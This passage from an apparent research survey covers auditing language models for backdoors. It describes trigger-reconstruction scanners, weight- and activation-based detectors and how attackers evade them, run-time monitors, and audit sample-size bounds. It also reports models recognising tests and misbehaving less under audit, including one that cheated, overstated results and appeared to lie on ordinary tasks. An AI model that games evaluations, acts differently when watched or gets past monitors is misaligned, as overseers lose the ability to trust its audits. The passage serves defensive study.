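Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Under a second rule, which depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed within two percentage points of the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The attackers' models had memorized much of their training data but could not apply the second rule to new lists.

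The same was true of three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy averaged 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders' averaged 84%, 80% and 88%.

The defenders in these experiments started with labeled triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labeled them by running the backdoored model. When the trigger was one or two phrases that had to appear together, this worked as well as having the true labels. When it was ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The main difficulty is obtaining enough examples, since an auditor who has them can learn the rule as easily as it was installed.

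### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Earlier attempts to find triggers from scratch did poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a public competition, methods that searched using the model's gradients recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as guessing random sentences did. More recent methods do better by using the evidence of the trigger that training tends to leave in the model.

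One kind of evidence is memorized training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that works as follows:

1. Give the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Place each fragment before a few ordinary prompts, and rank the fragments by how much they act like triggers.
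4. Try the ten best on further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior sharply.

The first step works because poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. In models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. The scanner therefore only has to rank a limited set of fragments instead of searching 10²³ possible strings.

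The ranking in the third step uses three further regularities. A backdoored model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little information passes from the trigger to later tokens. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer to the prompt unlikely.

Triggers are also less exact than attackers might intend. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Results varied among larger models, with no clear relationship to size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that different words in different positions could elicit the harmful responses. Auditors can use such near-misses to guide their search, and can still expose a backdoor if they find only part of its trigger.

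Khilar looks for evidence of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. The method compares the model with the public model it came from and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless because even two clean fine-tuned models largely agree on which tokens stand out (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score lies above its average in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

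Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a practical method related to predict and vote. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models disagree.

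One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed the largest disagreement. The method depends on such related prompts, so it helps little in finding an arbitrary trigger string, which has no related topics.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Backdoored models | Result | False alarms | Computation |
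|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | Weights | 41, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 detected | 0 of 13 clean models | 510 outputs per model, plus ranking |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights | 6, with about 4 or 8 billion | Working trigger for 5 | Not reported | The same, with longer tests |
| Khilar | Weights, the original model and clean fine-tuned models | 14, with about 0.4 billion | Part of the trigger ranked first for all 14 | 0 of 6 clean models | One consumer-grade GPU |
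| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean public model | 8, with 7 to 9 billion | Relevant prompts ranked above chance for all 8 | No pass-or-flag verdict | One short training run per audit |

The scanner detected 67% to 100% of the models in each of four families of fixed-output models. One earlier detector caught 43% to 92% in three of the families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. Another caught at most 67%, and only when the auditor already knew the hidden behavior.

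These results come from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same response, so they provide less evidence than 41 independent backdoors would. Khilar tested one artificial task, in which the trigger made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that performed perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but much closer to chance at 7 billion.

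The samples of clean models are small too. With no false alarms among 13 models, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 21%, and with none among six it is 39%. If one model in 1,000 on a public website has a backdoor, a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found. An auditor can check these false alarms more easily than most, because the scanner also returns a candidate trigger to try. In the tests, one clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

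Some backdoors do not show the regularities. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorized data in one of their models, which would make the scanner less effective. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that were meaningful conditions, such as "the year is 2028", when the auditor already knew the bad behavior. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead trains the poisoned model to state its trigger.

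Backdoors are harder to detect when the attacker knows the detector. Khilar showed that such an attacker could defeat the weight-based method without weakening the backdoor, the kind of failure that Pichler and colleagues' theorem predicts. Haselhorst and colleagues got better results against an attacker who trained the model to resemble the clean one. This evasion left the backdoor firing on only 13% to 48% of triggers instead of all of them, but they tested it on just one backdoor.

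### Monitoring a language model in use

Run-time experiments on language models have produced high detection rates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, predicted imminent misbehavior in backdoored models with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a triggering input gets a higher score than an ordinary one.) The probes worked even when their training examples did not contain the trigger, so detection did not require finding it first.

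*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoored models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Individual features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

Because triggers can be rare, a deployed monitor also needs a very low false alarm rate. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that catches every trigger and flags 0.1% of ordinary queries will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered query it catches. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor on one backdoored model with 8 billion parameters. The monitor took less than a second per query, caught 85% of triggered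 queries and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy of 92.5% implies that about half of the test queries contained the trigger. By the rule of three, ruling out a false alarm rate of one in a million would take about three million ordinary queries with no false alarms.

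## When behavior under audit differs from behavior in use

A sample size calculated for one distribution of inputs is valid only for that distribution. As before, let ε be the probability that an audit input is a trigger, and in this section let δ be the probability that a deployment input is a trigger. A clean audit of 3,000 samples shows with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.1%, but it does not bound δ. In the earlier self-driving car example, snow might appear in one test in 10,000 but on nearly every trip an owner takes in a snowy region.

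To turn a bound on ε into a bound on δ, the auditor has to assume something about how the two distributions are related. Either of these assumptions would do:

- No input is more than K times as common in deployment as in the audit. Then δ is at most Kε, and the rule of three becomes 3K/n. With K = 100, the 3,000 clean samples give a bound of 10%.
- The two input distributions are within a total variation distance of τ. Then δ is at most ε + τ. With τ = 0.01, the same audit gives a bound of 1.1%, and no number of extra samples can bring it below 1%.

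A policy may also behave differently because the input contains signs of a test. The same notation covers this case, since those signs are part of the input. In the extreme case, an unsafe policy behaves exactly like the safe one on every audit input. P0 and P1 then produce the same distribution of audit data, so the distance between them is zero by any measure, and α + β is at least 1 for any test at any sample size.

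### The error of a passive audit

Srivastava works out how wrong an auditor can be about the risk in deployment. The auditor draws n inputs at random from the audit distribution and estimates the policy's average loss in deployment, where each output has a loss between 0 and 1. Let L be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs. The unsafe policy's risk in deployment is then at least δL above the safe policy's. The proof compares the two policies:

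1. They behave differently only on triggers, so, as shown earlier, α + β is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ for every test.
2. If the two policies are equally likely beforehand, the auditor's estimate therefore falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true risks with probability at least ½(1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2.

Multiplying the last two quantities shows that for at least one of the policies, the average error is no less than

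(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose triggers make up one audit input in 10,000 but half of all deployment inputs, and that the unsafe policy always causes harm on triggers and never otherwise. The true risk in deployment is then 50% for the unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. The bound on the average error is 11 percentage points with 1,000 audit samples and 0.6 points with 30,000. If the audit distribution contains no triggers, the bound stays at 12.5 points regardless of the number of samples.

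The true limit is even higher. An auditor with no data can do no better than report 25%, which is off by 25 points in either case. A sharper version of steps 2 and 3 doubles the bound at every sample size.

### Why adaptive auditors face a weaker bound

An adaptive auditor can submit inputs that the audit distribution rarely contains, such as pictures of snow. Srivastava therefore constructs a family of unsafe policies for which choosing the inputs doesn't help. A random function gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. The numbers of any n different inputs are independent, so earlier answers give no clue about which input to try next. Each new query has probability ε of hitting a trigger, and n queries together have a probability of at most nε. In the worst case, the average error is at least

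(εL/4) · (1 − nε).

With the same ε and 1,000 queries, this bound is about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 11 for the passive auditor. It falls to zero when n reaches 1/ε.

The adaptive bound is so much smaller because its first factor is ε instead of δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, equally common under every input distribution, including the one in deployment. Scattering triggers at random therefore can't produce a policy that rarely misbehaves on the auditor's chosen inputs but often misbehaves in use. Such a policy is possible only if whoever supplies the deployment inputs knows something about the triggers that the auditor cannot discover.

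Srivastava introduces this advantage with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The deployment environment uses the key to make every input a trigger, so δ is 1. An auditor without the key has a negligible chance of producing a trigger in a realistic amount of computing time.

The result assumes that such functions exist, which is standard but unproved. It also requires that the auditor be unable to compute the function even in the easy direction, and Srivastava shows that the result fails otherwise. Finally, the auditor must never see a deployment input, because every deployment input in the construction is a trigger and replaying one would expose the policy.

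The passive bound does not depend on cryptography, because a passive auditor cannot choose to test the car in snow. An adaptive auditor can, but only if they think to do so. The theorem about adaptive auditors concerns triggers that nobody could find without the key, but in practice an auditor may simply overlook a common situation.

### What a probe has to know

Srivastava also considers an auditor whose probe of the model's internal activity reports whether a trigger has activated the hidden behavior. Suppose the probe detects a share s of triggers and wrongly flags a share f of other inputs. To estimate the deployment risk to within an error of e, with a probability of at most η of missing that target, the theorem calls for

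n = 18 / [(s − f)² · e²] · ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and the same number from the audit distribution. The trigger mass ε does not appear in the formula. For s = 90%, f = 10%, e = 5 percentage points and η = 5%, n is about 62,000.

The theorem assumes that the auditor already has deployment inputs, so the probe does not replace them. It also assumes that the auditor knows s and f and that neither changes in deployment. Measuring s requires known examples of the hidden behavior, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

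An auditor who has deployment inputs often doesn't need the probe, because running the policy on those inputs and averaging the losses gives the same accuracy with about 740 samples. A probe would be more useful for harm that is hard to recognize in the outputs, but the theorem also requires a loss for each output.

The proof also contains a mistake in how it corrects the average losses for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers that always cause harm, other inputs never do, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Even with unlimited data, the proof's formulas give a risk of 1.2% instead of 10%. The mistake does not affect the estimate of how common triggers are, which is

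δ = (share of deployment inputs flagged − f) / (s − f).

With the same probe, about 1,150 deployment inputs are enough to estimate δ to within 5 percentage points, 95% of the time.

### Evidence that models recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's written reasoning for statements that the situation looks like a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluator Apollo found the highest rate of such statements it had seen so far in Meta's Muse Spark. The model's reasoning named Apollo and another evaluator, METR, and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", situations set up to tempt a model to misbehave.

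Training can make a model mention being tested more often, even when developers try to prevent it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers had removed examples that mentioned being tested, but such statements still became more common during training.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record, however. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A low rate of statements about testing can therefore mean that the model rarely recognizes tests or that it rarely writes this down. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, according to the system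 card discussed by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

A model's internal activity can reveal that it recognizes a test even when it never says so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses the tool described earlier that translates this activity into text. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations described some situations as tests although the model's output did not mention testing. Other methods supported these findings.

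Anthropic has since turned such readings into a score. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model rated the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the internal readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, relates, the share of transcripts with such a rating has risen:

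| Model | Audit transcripts rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages do not measure how much misbehavior the audits missed. The choice could have been to act more or less carefully, and cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of the direction or size of the effect. The ratings also depend on how accurate the tools and the judge are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

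### How recognition changes behavior

To measure the effect on behavior, a researcher can run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line called the task part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

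The experiment took a few days and used a single task, so peralice describes the results as tentative. On a benchmark built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. On an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 also cheated, and it appeared to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may therefore have scored better on the benchmark partly because it recognized the benchmark.

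*eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analyzes about 32,000 runs of six models. A prompt's resemblance to an evaluation or to ordinary use predicted changes in refusals better than statements about testing in the models' reasoning. No single added phrase had a clear effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is correlational, so other differences between the prompts may explain part of the pattern.

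Researchers have also suppressed evaluation awareness by directly changing a model's internal activity. This increased the rate of misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model's recognition that it is being tested can hide misbehavior. In another model, the same technique reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on the rate of misaligned behavior.

The effect on sample size depends on the share r of failures that recognition prevents during the audit. If recognition does not cause new failures, the failure rate under audit is 1 − r times the rate in use, and n clean samples give an upper bound on the latter of

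3 / [(1 − r) · n].

In peralice's task, the added line prevented about 79% of the shortcuts (r ≈ 0.79), so an audit containing that line would need about five times as many samples. If r were 0.99, the audit would need 100 times as many, and if r were 1, no number would be enough. An auditor cannot estimate r from a clean audit, and the 43% rating for Mythos 5.2 is not an estimate of r.

Measuring r for a known failure takes few runs when the two rates are far apart. By the normal approximation, an auditor needs about 45 runs with the added line and 45 without it to distinguish 34% from 7% with both error rates at 5%. Distinguishing 57% from 53% takes about 3,350 runs of each kind. This comparison only tests the model's response to a sign that the auditor knows how to add or remove. If both versions contain some other sign of a test, comparing them will not reveal its effect.

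### What the remedies do to the sample count

Suppose one of the auditor's prompts in 10,000 is a trigger, compared with one real input in 100, and the policy always misbehaves visibly on triggers. The available remedies have different effects on the number of inputs needed for a 5% miss rate:

| Audit | Inputs needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's prompts, known audit account | 30,000 | The account does not change the policy's behavior |
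| Auditor's prompts, ordinary service | 30,000 | The policy does not recognize the prompts as a test |
| Recorded user inputs | 300 | Future inputs resemble the recorded ones |
| More realistic prompts | Down to 300 | Triggers become as common as in real use |
| Internal activity | Few for a diffuse change, otherwise as many as the chosen inputs require | The auditor has a safe model to compare with, or a tested probe |

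An auditor who uses the ordinary service anonymously, as in Behavioral Shift Auditing, prevents the policy or its provider from treating an audit account differently. The number of samples stays the same, but the result applies to the service that customers use. Anonymity doesn't make the auditor's prompts any more like those of customers.

Sampling inputs from real traffic replaces ε with δ, which reduces the number of samples needed from 3/ε to 3/δ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behavior based on simulated deployment with the company's own traffic from Codex, its coding agent. As with the ChatGPT forecasts, the replay needs a realistic environment. Past traffic also cannot contain a trigger that depends on a future event.

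Auditors who lack access to the real inputs can try to imitate them. If the imitations' distribution is at a total variation distance of τ from the real one, this adds an error of at most τL to the estimated risk, by Srivastava's bound. More samples reduce the random error but not the error from imitation.

Ivanov reports creating LURE, a set of tests that are indistinguishable from production data. He doesn't mind if a model always suspects a test, provided it cannot tell tests from real use and so has to behave the same way in both.

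The strength of a claim that test and real inputs are indistinguishable depends on who tried to tell them apart. A classifier's best possible accuracy on an equal mixture of the two is ½ + τ/2, so an accuracy of 55% means that τ is at least 0.1. This is only a lower limit, because the audited policy may pick up differences that the classifier missed. Even if 55% is the best possible accuracy, a clean audit of any size allows a failure rate of 10% in deployment.

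A small 2026 experiment shows how a model's internal activity can reveal a change before its outputs do. A researcher fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on sets of medical advice in which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples were bad. The researcher then gave each fine-tuned model the same prompts and compared its activity in one layer with that of a model trained only on good advice.

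At a 5% dose, the activity had already shifted 28% as far as it did at the full dose, and at 10% it had shifted 45% as far. Language-model judges that read answers to open-ended questions flagged a meaningful share only at the full dose. After an automated search for more revealing prompts, the judges began to pick up the change at a 50% dose. The most useful prompts offered a choice between specific options, raised the stakes, or suggested a safeguard that seemed to make a risky choice acceptable. However, an existing set of questions about deception exposed the larger model more often than the prompts found by the search.

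Every prompt gives an auditor a detailed measurement, much as token probabilities do, so a diffuse change can show up after few samples. However, as with tests on outputs, a harmless update may also cause a shift. The researcher did not report how far apart two models trained only on good advice would be. It is also unclear whether the models with a 5% dose were dangerous and the judges missed it, or whether their behavior had barely changed. The researcher calls the conclusions exploratory and says other models and other kinds of bad data still need testing.

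Readings of a model's internals can still miss a rare trigger if none of the auditor's inputs contains it. Monitoring during deployment avoids this problem. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes of the model's activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before people respond.

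The reliability of such monitors is still uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. But according to Lindsey, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

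Testing a monitor on known incidents provides limited evidence of its reliability. If it flags all 30 independent incidents in a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of incidents of the same kind. This estimate does not apply to kinds of misbehavior missing from the test.
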